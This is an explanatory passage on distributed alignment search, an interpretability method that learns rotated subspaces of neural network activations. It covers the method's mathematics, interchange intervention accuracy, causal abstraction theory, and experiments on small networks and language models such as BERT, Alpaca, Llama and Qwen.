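If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace and can take its value from a different source:

h\* = R⁻¹[Proj₀(R h(b)) + Σ_j Proj_j(R h(s_j))].

An equivalent formula for one variable is easier to picture. Put the directions that span Y₁ into the columns of a matrix U, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then

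h\* = h(b) + U Uᵀ[h(s) − h(b)].

The intervention takes the difference between source and base, keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base. In the example, U is the single column (0.94, 0.34), the direction that carries *p*. The difference between source and base is also (0.94, 0.34), so it lies entirely in the subspace and the intervention adds all of it.

The second formula also shows that DAS finds a subspace rather than a particular set of axes inside it. Rotating the columns of U within the subspace leaves U Uᵀ unchanged, so a single axis of a ten-dimensional aligned subspace doesn't necessarily mean anything. For the same reason, a researcher testing one variable can learn only the columns of U instead of the full rotation, as in the version of DAS described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). For a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional vector,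 that means learning about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the correct rotation angle for a trained network in advance, so DAS learns it from examples. Each example consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to copy, and the algorithm's output after the swap. That output serves as the label, and it may differ from the network's normal answers to the base and to every source.

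The training loss adds up the disagreement over all the examples:

Loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output for b after its swap, algorithm's output for b after its swap).

CE stands for cross-entropy. When the algorithm gives one definite answer, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. Gradients pass back from the loss through the network's frozen later layers to the rotation, which gradient descent then updates. An ordinary update could distort lengths and angles, so Geiger and colleagues use a standard software method that describes an orthogonal matrix by numbers that can change freely. In two dimensions, the only number needed is the angle of rotation.

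Suppose that DAS starts from the unit axes in the AND network and turns them gradually. To get a probability of "true" from the output o, let us use the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−o)). For the pair that failed earlier, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the results are:

| Angle | Output o after the swap | Loss on this pair | Correct pairs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.83 | 15 |
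| 10° | −0.06 | 0.72 | 15 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.65 | 16 |

The number of correct pairs stays at 15 until the angle reaches about 14°, so gradient descent could not use accuracy alone to adjust the angle. The loss decreases steadily, so its gradient gives the direction in which to rotate.

Any angle between about 14° and 23° gives a perfect score for V₁, so a perfect score locates the direction only roughly in this network. This is because the output depends only on which side of a threshold the answer falls, not on how far it is from the threshold.

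Gradient descent can also converge on a rotation that is not the best one. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

IIA is the share of interventions after which the translated output of the network equals the output of the algorithm. For an algorithm with *m* variables, each with its own source, and *n* possible inputs,

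IIA = (1/n^(m+1)) Σ [network's output after its swap = algorithm's output after its swap],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. The sum runs over every choice of base and sources. Four inputs give 16 combinations with one source and 64 with two. A task with 81 inputs already gives 6,561 and 531,441, so researchers who study language models have to use a sample.

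If the base and all the sources are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the network's accuracy at matching the algorithm. A network's mistakes therefore usually limit its IIA. For example, if a network solves a task 85% of the time and the proposed algorithm solves it perfectly, a researcher should not expect an IIA of 100%, even if the network uses the right variables. Researchers can address this by testing only inputs that the network handles correctly, or by proposing an algorithm that makes the same mistakes.

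The score for a useless alignment depends on the task, as the 75% in the AND example illustrates. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured this baseline by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. The baseline was about 50% for two of the algorithms tested and about 60% for two others, so the same IIA would be further above the baseline for some algorithms than for others.

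An intermediate score can also hide a simple pattern of success and failure. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to work out whether

(A and B) or C

is true, where A, B and C are each true half the time. They used DAS to look for the final answer at an early site and found a subspace with an IIA of about 78%. The alignment worked well among inputs for which "A and B" was false, where the answer is simply C. They concluded that the subspace tracked C and not the whole answer.

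A calculation supports this reading. If the subspace carried exactly C, the swap would fail only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source. The first happens half the time and the second 37.5% of the time, so IIA would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.375, or about 81%, close to the observed 78%. A researcher who saw only the 78% might have concluded that the subspace carried a noisy version of the full answer.

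### What the researcher has to supply

DAS tests an algorithm that the researcher supplies. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) contrasts it with methods that try to discover the high-level variables. The choice of algorithm affects how much a successful alignment explains about the network. If the algorithm's only variable is the final answer, DAS will probably find a near-perfect alignment close to the network's output, but this doesn't explain how the network reached the answer.

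The researcher must also choose the site. The AND network has only one hidden layer, but a language model has an activation vector at every layer and position in the text. With 32 layers and 20 positions, there are 640 sites, and each needs its own search. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce the computation this takes by comparing the effects of changing the algorithm's variables with the effects of changing many candidate sites, and matching them jointly.

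Finally, researchers using standard DAS have to search for the subspace size by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out. A subspace that is too small cannot hold the variable, while one that is too large may also carry over other information from the source, just as copying both units of the AND network brought over *q* as well as *p*.

A low score may therefore reflect the wrong subspace size, algorithm, or site. Wu and colleagues add that a rotation could miss a variable that the network encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

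### Learning the size of the subspace

For a vector with 1,024 dimensions, standard DAS would in principle need a separate search for every subspace size from 1 to 1,024. Wu and colleagues avoided these searches with Boundless DAS, which learns the size and the rotation together.

A size is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot adjust it a little at a time. Boundless DAS instead learns boundaries that can fall anywhere along the list of rotated coordinates, and gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For a variable with a lower boundary *a* and an upper boundary *c*, the weight of coordinate *i* is

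m_i = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((c − i)/β).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a "temperature" that sets how gradual the boundaries are. The intervention mixes the base and the source according to these weights:

new y_i = (1 − m_i) × (base y_i) + m_i × (source y_i).

Suppose the upper boundary is at 3.5 and the lower one is too far away to matter. The weights of the first six coordinates are then:

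| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the higher temperature, moving the boundary slightly changes several weights at once, so the loss can show whether a larger or smaller subspace would work better. The temperature falls during training until each weight is almost 0 or 1, and the researchers round the weights for the final evaluation. In this example, the result is an ordinary DAS swap of three coordinates. Each variable needs only one block of neighbouring coordinates, because the rotation can bring any direction into the block.

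Wu and colleagues examined 100 training runs on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with only 5–10% of the dimensions, and accuracy held steady as the subspace shrank. In the unsuccessful runs, the subspace shrank to nothing.

A search can also fail when the learned subspaces stay large, so copying much of a network's state doesn't guarantee a high score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS on two versions of a language model to look for the carry digit in arithmetic problems. The learned subspaces occupied about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. Boundless DAS doesn't choose the site either, so Wu and colleagues trained it separately at many positions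 in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

### Comparison with probes and unit swaps

Linear probing and DAS can both find a direction in activation space, but they use different evidence. Researchers train a probe to predict a variable from recorded activations, whereas they train DAS to find a direction that makes the model produce the right output after a swap.

In the AND network, the first unit, h₁, is −0.34 or 0 when *p* is false and 0.60 or 0.94 when *p* is true. A probe that checks whether h₁ exceeds 0.3 therefore reads *p* perfectly, even though swapping h₁ fails. A probe along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is also perfect, so probe accuracy cannot distinguish this direction from h₁, but swapping can. Researchers can combine the methods by training a probe and then swapping the subspace its weights span.

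DAS can also handle some codes that no linear probe can decode. Suppose a network represents "true" by two coordinates with the same sign, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and "false" by coordinates with opposite signs, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the coordinates separates true from false. Copying both coordinates still transfers the value, because the researcher does not need to decode them to copy them. A linear probe can handle rotation alone, because it can weight the units in any way.

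Swapping whole units is a special case of DAS in which the new axes are the unit axes, perhaps in a different order. Before DAS, researchers had to search through sets of units, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten units from a layer of 1,000. To keep the search manageable in their comparison, Geiger and colleagues tested only blocks of neighbouring units.

They also compared each learned rotation with the nearest alignment to whole units. To find that alignment, they took the entry in the rotation matrix with the largest absolute value and paired the new axis and unit it links. They then crossed out both and repeated the process. For the AND network, this pairs y₁ with h₁ and y₂ with h₂, which is the alignment that fails.

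Like DAS, the unit-level method differential binary masking learns by gradient descent. It selects individual units by the effects of interventions on them. If DAS finds a better alignment than a well-trained mask of the same size at the same site, the likely reason is that DAS can choose directions rather than only individual units, but that freedom also gives DAS more ways to fit its training examples.

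### Causal abstraction theory

The standard that DAS applies comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers have also used the theory to study weather patterns and human brains. Its basic requirement is that two routes lead to the same place. One route intervenes on the detailed model and translates the result into high-level terms. The other translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the simple model. In symbols,

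τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, x is the input, I←i is an intervention that sets the network variables I to the values i, and τ is the translation.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to variables that share the same units. Ordinary interventions replace a unit's mechanism entirely. But copying *p* alone in the AND network requires each unit's new value to depend on both the source's *p* and the base's *q*. The paper therefore allows interventions that transform the old mechanism into a new one, which can keep part of what the old one did.

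This class is so broad that many of its members do not isolate any one part of a network. The theory singles out those that behave like ordinary interventions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. Swaps in subspaces at right angles to each other satisfy both conditions. For example, a researcher can copy y₁ from one source and y₂ from another in either order and get the same state.

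In this theory, DAS has two stages. The rotation redescribes the network without losing any information. The AND network, for example, becomes a model in which y₁ = *p*, y₂ = *q* and

o = 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8.

The second stage simplifies this model into the algorithm, and it does lose information. *Causal Abstraction* breaks this simplification down into ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that mean the same thing. For a ten-dimensional subspace in a layer of 1,000 units, the researcher ignores 990 coordinates, treats the remaining ten as one variable, and sorts their possible values into categories such as true and false.

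The basic requirement is all-or-nothing, whereas IIA uses an average to measure how close a network comes to meeting it. Other researchers have proposed using the largest error instead, and by that standard the unit alignment of the AND network would fail.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers do not agree on when to use each of several related notions of abstraction, and that earlier work treated distributed abstraction only implicitly. They define it formally using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and composition. They also propose a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must correspond to its own arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed model. A high IIA does not establish this correspondence, because IIA measures only whether the final outputs match.

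*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* objects that definitions like the 2025 one can accept an algorithm that misdescribes the network's computation. Suppose a network component squares its input, and the algorithm has a step that copies the input instead. If the only inputs tested are 0 and 1, the algorithm passes every test, but it gives the wrong prediction for an input of 2. A defender could reply that the algorithm is a valid abstraction for the inputs it covers. The objection is that mechanistic interpretability aims to find out how a network computes its answers, and different computations can give the same answers on a limited set of inputs.

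## Experiments on networks trained for one known task

Researchers can most easily study the risk of accepting the wrong algorithm in a network that does one simple task, because they can write down several algorithms for the task and compare how well each matches the network under intervention. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with two such experiments. Both gave a perfect score, but a further test suggested that the network stored a relation between its inputs in one experiment and the inputs themselves in the other.

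### Comparing two pairs of objects

The first task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the network has to decide whether two pairs are alike in being the same or different:

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is false for (A, B, C, C).

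Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random vector and trained a network with three layers of rectified units, each 16 or 32 units wide. After 1.92 million examples it answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects it had never seen. They then proposed three algorithms:

- "Both equalities" works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results.
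- "Left equality" works out whether w = x and leaves the rest to the final step.
- "First object" copies w and leaves everything else to the final step.

All three always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary behavior is not evidence for one over another. Their scores under intervention differed greatly. The table gives the best IIA for each; guessing would score about 0.50.

| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Blocks of units, layer 1 | Nearest unit alignment, layer 1 |
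|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score gave each equality 8 of the layer's 16 dimensions, although a single direction for each already reached 0.88.

The gap between 1.00 and 0.60 overstates the advantage over whole units. The search over blocks of neighbouring units tried only 32 candidates and missed the nearest unit alignment, which scored 0.73. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reran the experiment with a better search, which built each set by repeatedly adding the unit that helped most, but whole units still generally did worst.

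The fall in later layers fits the order of steps in the algorithm. If the third layer holds only the final answer, it has no separate equalities to copy. Copying the final answer instead would give the predicted output only when y and z have the same relation in the source as in the base, which happens about half the time. But the fall disappeared in the rerun with curved changes of coordinates, so the network may still hold the equalities in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

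The scores in the table are the best of three searches, measured on the examples DAS learned from. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them. A rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters, and DAS had 640,000 examples. The rerun found the same pattern on new examples, and in small untrained networks DAS could not raise the score above chance. Choosing the best search is reasonable when the aim is to test whether a good rotation exists. However, all three searches used the same trained network, so they do not show how often training leads to this solution.

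### A relation without its objects

A network could pass the test for "left equality" by storing w and x and comparing them later. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether the first layer stored the relation itself. A hand-built example shows what that would involve. Suppose each object is a single number, and two rectified units compare w with x:

h₁ = max(0, w − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − w)

Later layers add the two activations and classify the pair as equal if the sum is 0. The pair (4, 4) gives the activations (0, 0), and the pair (3, 5) gives (0, 2). With (4, 4) as the base and (3, 5) as the source, copying the value of the equality variable from the source should make the network classify the base pair as different. Copying h₁ has no effect, because it is 0 on both inputs. Copying h₂ works here but would fail if the source were (5, 3). Copying the component along the direction (1, 1)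 works for every source. Here it changes the base's activations to (1, 1), which add up to 2.

The sum of the two units shows whether the objects are equal, but neither unit alone does. The original objects also can't be recovered from the units, since (3, 5) and (7, 9) both give (0, 2).

Geiger and colleagues looked for the objects in the trained network by freezing the rotation they had found and learning a second rotation inside the left-equality subspace. They searched for a subspace half as large that carried the identity of the first object. The best score was 0.51, and they concluded that the network had learned an abstract relation.

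The failure to find the first object in the subspace adds little evidence, because a search of the whole layer had already failed and every direction in the subspace is also a direction in the layer. A failure under intervention also does not mean that the information is absent. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the score for "first object" stayed near 50% even with curved coordinates, but further experiments suggested that the hidden layers encoded the object's identity.

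The hand-built example also shows that an intervention can create activations that no input produces. The swap gives (1, 1), but w − x and x − w cannot both be positive. DAS and other intervention methods often create such states, as Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). This is harmless in the example because later layers depend only on the sum. But if a later unit switched on only when h₁ and h₂ were both positive, the swap would activate it even though no real input can, and the output could then match the prediction for the wrong reason.

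### A perfect score for the wrong variable

The second experiment used a language task called MoNLI. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. The network has to predict whether the first sentence entails the second. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the pattern, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

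The proposed algorithm has two variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and the other records whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the answer.

Geiger and colleagues tested this algorithm on BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, after training it further until it made no errors on the task. They examined the 768-dimensional vector at a marker that comes before the sentences, because BERT bases its final classification on that position. At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable, and 0.96 with 64. At layers 7 and 11, the best scores were 0.67 and 0.92.

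The nearest unit alignment scored only 0.51 at layer 9. The preprint also reports scores for the search over blocks of units, but all nine are identical to those for the first task, which suggests a copying error. The 0.51 is therefore the safer comparison. It shows that this rotation was far from the unit axes, but it is not a strong test of units, because a search designed to find good sets of units might have done better.

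Overfitting is also a more serious risk here. A rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, and DAS learned from at most 24,000 examples. High scores on those examples alone would be much weaker evidence than in the first experiment.

The researchers concluded that the word-entailment subspace held a "data structure" containing the two words, not a record of whether one entailed the other. At first it had seemed to hold a relation, like the subspace in the first task. To check, they again searched inside it, this time for the identity of a word, and got a score of 0.98.

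The first test could not have shown this. Copying the whole subspace copies both words, and if later layers compare the words, the network behaves as if the researchers had copied the relation. Copying half the subspace can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the base contains "poodle" and "dog", the source contains "mammal" and "animal", and neither has a negation. The first word entails the second in both pairs. If the subspace held only the relation, its content would be the same on both inputs, and copying any part of it would change nothing. If it holds two words, copying only the first gives "mammal" and "dog", and the network should no longer output entailment.

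A researcher who stopped at the score of 1.00 would have reported that BERT had computed the relation by layer 9. The score was an accurate measure of the swaps, but the label on the variable was wrong, or at least premature. This could matter to someone who wanted to edit the network. If they assumed that it stored the relation, they would target the whole subspace and might not realize that they could change each word separately.

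Even "word identity" may be too specific a description of what the subspace encodes. The predicted answer depends only on which word is more general, and the researchers used only pairs in which one word was more general than the other. A subspace that encoded how general each word is, with "poodle" low and "animal" high, could pass the same test without encoding the identity of either word. To rule this out, researchers would need a task in which two equally general words lead to different answers.

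The experiment also shows that low scores call for some caution, because gradient descent can miss a better subspace. When DAS searched the whole of layer 9 for a 128-dimensional subspace representing a word, it reached 0.93. When it searched only inside the 256-dimensional entailment subspace, again using 128 dimensions, it reached 0.98. The better subspace was also available to the first search.

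### Networks that count

Grant and colleagues, including the PDP founder James McClelland, studied number variables by comparing several algorithms across several kinds of network. They adapted a task that psychologists had used with people whose language lacks exact number words. The network reads between 1 and 20 item symbols, followed by a trigger symbol. It must then produce one response symbol for each item, followed by an end symbol. The training sequences are not labeled with their number, and the researchers left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test generalization.

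Two of their networks, a GRU and an LSTM, are recurrent, which means that they read one symbol at a time and keep a single state vector that they update at each step. The researchers tested two programs that such a network might use:

- "Up-Down" has one Count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and a Phase that records whether the trigger has appeared. It stops when the Count returns to zero.
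- "Up-Up" has a Demo Count for items and a Resp Count for responses, and stops when the two are equal.

Suppose a network has seen three items and given one response, so its Count is 2 and it should give two more responses. If the researchers copy in a Count of 1 from another run, it should give one more and stop. A swap succeeds only if the network gets every remaining symbol right, so chance is well below 0.50. The researchers trained five networks of each type and tested each alignment on new swaps.

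| Network and task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate symbols | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LSTM, separate symbols | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GRU, shared symbol | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, shared symbol | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When items and responses had separate symbols, both networks closely matched Up-Down. With the same symbol for both, the LSTM matched Up-Down about as closely as before, but the GRU matched it poorly. The GRU still solved the task, so Up-Down failed to explain how it did so in this case.

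Plots of the GRU's state suggested why. With separate symbols, the state moved along a line as items arrived, jumped to a parallel line at the trigger, and then moved back. With a shared symbol, it jumped to the start of the parallel line and moved in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the number of items. The researchers wrote a new program to describe this movement, but its IIA was only 58%.

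Grant and colleagues then relaxed DAS by allowing axes that were not at right angles. The scores for the GRU with a shared symbol rose to 0.99 for Count and Phase, but also to 0.97 and 0.98 for the two counts of Up-Up. The Count equals the Demo Count minus the Resp Count, which may explain how both programs could fit. They did not conclude that the network contained either program's variables in the way the other GRU contained a Count. Their new program still reached only 89% on this network, so the relaxed method did not make every program fit, but it made the scores less useful for deciding which program a network had learned.

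The study also includes a small test of single units in a 20-unit LSTM, where two units closely followed the Count. Copying both gave the predicted behavior on only 40% of trials, and the failures showed no clear pattern, such as being wrong by one. A single learned direction from the relaxed method, spread across the units, reached 83%. The researchers picked the two units for their correlation with the Count, so other units might have worked better.

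Transformers solved the task differently. Two-layer transformers appeared to recount the whole sequence at every step, counting each item as +1 and each response as −1. The best IIA for the Count in these networks was about 0.13. Replacing a whole state vector after the first layer left the answer unchanged in 96% of trials in one version, which would not happen if that vector held a running total needed at the next step. The IIA for the individual +1 and −1 values was 0.80, and rose to 0.94 when the researchers added blank symbols so that an item's position no longer indicated how many items came before it.

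Grant and colleagues also proved that to pass a running total from each position to the next, a transformer needs at least one attention layer per step. A two-layer transformer therefore cannot do this for a sequence of 20 items, so perfect performance on a counting task is no evidence that the network keeps such a total.

### How exact the symbolic accounts are

Smolensky hypothesized in 1988 that precise accounts are generally available only at the level of units. The equality network is an exception, at least for the swaps tested. The counting networks are closer to what he expected, even though the rules of counting are exact.

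In the GRUs, swaps of the Count failed more often when the numbers were large and when the two counts were far apart. A variable in an ordinary computer program would copy 17 as reliably as 3. People show similar effects when they compare numbers, and Grant and colleagues described the networks' variables as "graded" and "symbol-like". But the pattern may partly reflect the data. A network that counts to 15 passes through all the smaller numbers, so both the networks and DAS were trained on small numbers more often. Some of the errors could therefore come from the search for the rotation and not from the network's representation.

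Wider GRUs also tended to match Up-Down better. The researchers speculated that the subspaces for two variables are more likely to be at right angles when there are more dimensions. If so, some of the mismatch in small networks comes from having too few dimensions, and it may not be evidence that concepts are inherently imprecise descriptions.

Grant and colleagues regard symbolic rules as useful for predicting and controlling networks, but not as a complete account of them. They expect training to bring networks closer to exact rules under idealized conditions, and they note that their networks were trained only on correct examples of one narrow task.

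Smolensky has since helped to test a more ambitious kind of symbolic account. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as reversing a list of letters. In a recurrent network trained for this, an encoder compresses the list into one vector, and a decoder uses the vector to produce the answer. The researchers fitted an equation that approximates this vector by applying a learned linear transformation to tensor products of letters and positions. When they gave the decoder the equation's vector instead of the encoder's, the networks' behavior changed little, if at all.

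McCoy and colleagues replaced the whole vector, so anything the equation left out could no longer help the decoder. In the DAS experiments, by contrast, activity outside the proposed variables can still contribute to the answer. Their result suggests that the symbolic description captured nearly everything the decoder needed, even though the match between the vectors was approximate. But the result concerns only what the vector contains. The decoder is still the original network, and the equation does not explain how it produces the reversed list from the vector.

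## Experiments on pretrained language models

The equality and counting networks each learned a single task, so most of their activity could serve it. A pretrained language model learns to predict text of every kind, and whatever method it uses to answer one question shares activation vectors with everything else it does. Wu and colleagues applied DAS to such a model in 2023, the same year DAS appeared. They chose Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, and knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large general-purpose model.

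### Price ranges in Alpaca

The prompt told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if an item cost between two amounts, and then gave the price. All amounts lay between $0.00 and $9.99. Alpaca was right 85% of the time on ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. The researchers left out other widths because the model made errors on them.

They compared four algorithms:

- "Left boundary" checks whether the price is above the lower limit and leaves the rest to the final step.
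- "Left and right boundary" checks each limit separately, then combines the results.
- "Mid-point distance" finds the middle of the range and compares the price's distance from it with half the range's width.
- "Bracket identity" stores the range as one item and checks the price against it in the final step.

All four causal models always give the right answer, but they predict different results from swaps. Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 falls between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $9.00 falls between $3.00 and $8.00. Both answers are "no". Copying the result of the lower-limit check from the source should change the base's answer to "yes", because $9.00 passes that check and $1.50 passes the upper one. Copying the source's mid-point of $5.50 should leave the answer at "no", because $1.50 is $4.00 away and half the base's range is only $2.00. Copying the source's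 whole range should also leave it at "no".

| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary algorithms did at least as well as expected given Alpaca's own accuracy, while the other two did only slightly better than a random rotation.

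The boundary checks aligned best at layer 10, one or two positions after the price. The scores dropped suddenly at the next four positions, but in later layers they were high again at the last position of the prompt. Wu and colleagues inferred that Alpaca finishes the checks around layer 10 and later copies the results to the position where it produces its answer. They searched only every fifth layer, so the depth is approximate.

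The alignment also carried over to new prompts. The researchers learned a rotation for "left boundary" using only the range $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. A price of $4.00 fails the lower-limit check in the first range and passes it in the second, so a subspace tied to particular prices should have done worse. For the algorithm with both boundaries, adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the best IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" lowered it by the same amount. With that change, the scores fell mainly at the last position in the top layers, where the model is turning its result into a particular word.

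The new-prompt tests matter because a large model has many directions that DAS can align with by accident. Boundless DAS, the version that learns the subspace size, found alignments with an IIA of up to 69% in a copy of LLaMA with random weights. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The IIA of these accidental alignments fell to 0% on every new-prompt test.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71, which Wu and colleagues contrasted with an accuracy of zero. That contrast makes the result look stronger than it is, because a swap that does nothing can count as a success. Suppose the right answer is "yes", Alpaca says "no", and the swap should make "no" the right answer. If the swap has no effect, Alpaca still says "no" and is scored as correct. If about half the swaps call for a change, an alignment whose swaps did nothing would score about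 0.50 on these prompts.

### Months, weekdays and sums in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that language models arrange months in a circle in activation space, so the model might move six steps around the circle. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

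The researchers used DAS to look for three variables at the last position of the prompt: the starting item, the number to add, and the answer. They found the first two just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, and the third just after it.

| Task | Starting item | Number to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
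| Plain addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

After the block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests the block combines the two inputs. The low input scores for plain addition may mean the model has already begun to merge the two numbers by then.

The 85% result is consistent with the answer subspace containing either a month or a number. If it contained the number 14, copying it into another question about months would still produce February, because later layers would convert the number to a month. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers copied activity between the months task and addition. Content from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a months question with "February", and content from the August question made it complete an addition with 14 or 114. Swaps from months into addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time,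 and never a month. Questions whose answer was March produced different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15. "Answer month" is therefore the wrong label for the subspace at layer 18, just as "word entailment" was the wrong label in BERT.

This also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama always answered month questions correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was larger. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the content into an addition problem still produced the correct sum in 63% of swaps, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

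Two details complicate this account. The swaps between tasks used both tasks' subspaces together, up to 32 dimensions, so they show that the contents are compatible but not that the subspaces are identical. Weekdays fitted the pattern only if the researchers counted Monday as 5, and they had no good explanation for this.

The study then moved from subspaces to neurons. Each neuron in the feed-forward block adds a multiple of a fixed vector *d* to the residual stream. The researchers measured how much of that vector lies in the answer subspace:

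ω = (length of the part of *d* in the subspace) / (length of *d*).

For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions and a 16-dimensional subspace, ω would be about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of the block, had an ω above 0.4 for addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons that exceeded the same threshold for months and weekdays were all among the 28.

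Many of these neurons have describable roles. Two track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing both shifts probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Others follow cycles of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. But no single neuron represents the sum. Neurons with the same cycle each shift the activation vector by a different amount, and only the total of these shifts gives the correct position in the cycle. This fits Smolensky's view well, because the number is a pattern across units that each have a narrower meaning of their own.

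### One subspace across contexts and languages

Llama's calculations with months and sums share an arithmetic step, so some overlap is unsurprising. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested for a shared mechanism in a case where linguists disagree about whether to expect one. Their prompts gave one object two colors: "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other prompts replaced the painting with a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. Formal semantics treats these contexts separately because they follow different logics, while the linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that all of them involve the same mental operation.

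The researchers used DAS to find a subspace that selects which context the model reads from. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the swap made the model switch to the painting's color this often:

| Swapped subspace | Switches to the painting's color |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

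The random direction scores so well because a swap along any direction carries over some of the source's color. In a separate control, the source's painting had a different color from the base's. The model then switched to the color of the base's painting, and it named the source's color at most 13% of the time. The subspace therefore seems to carry the choice of context and not the color itself.

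To measure sharing, Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one type of context and applied it unchanged to the others. Their index places the result between a random subspace and the type the subspace was trained on:

index = (rate on other types − random rate) / (rate on own type − random rate).

If the three rates are 83%, 38% and 100%, the index is 0.45/0.62, or 0.73. Qwen averaged 0.73, Pythia-2.8b 0.89 and Falcon3-3B 0.71. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had a run below 0.7, so "mostly shared" is a safer description for those two.

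Another experiment found separate subspaces for reporting an object's color and for applying a rule based on that color. The prompt added a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the color that Qwen reported did so every time, but never changed which person Qwen chose. A second subspace always changed the person, but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the first subspace also changed the person 49% of the time. A researcher who tested only the reported color would have had a perfect score for a "color" variable and missed the part of the activity that the model used for the rule.

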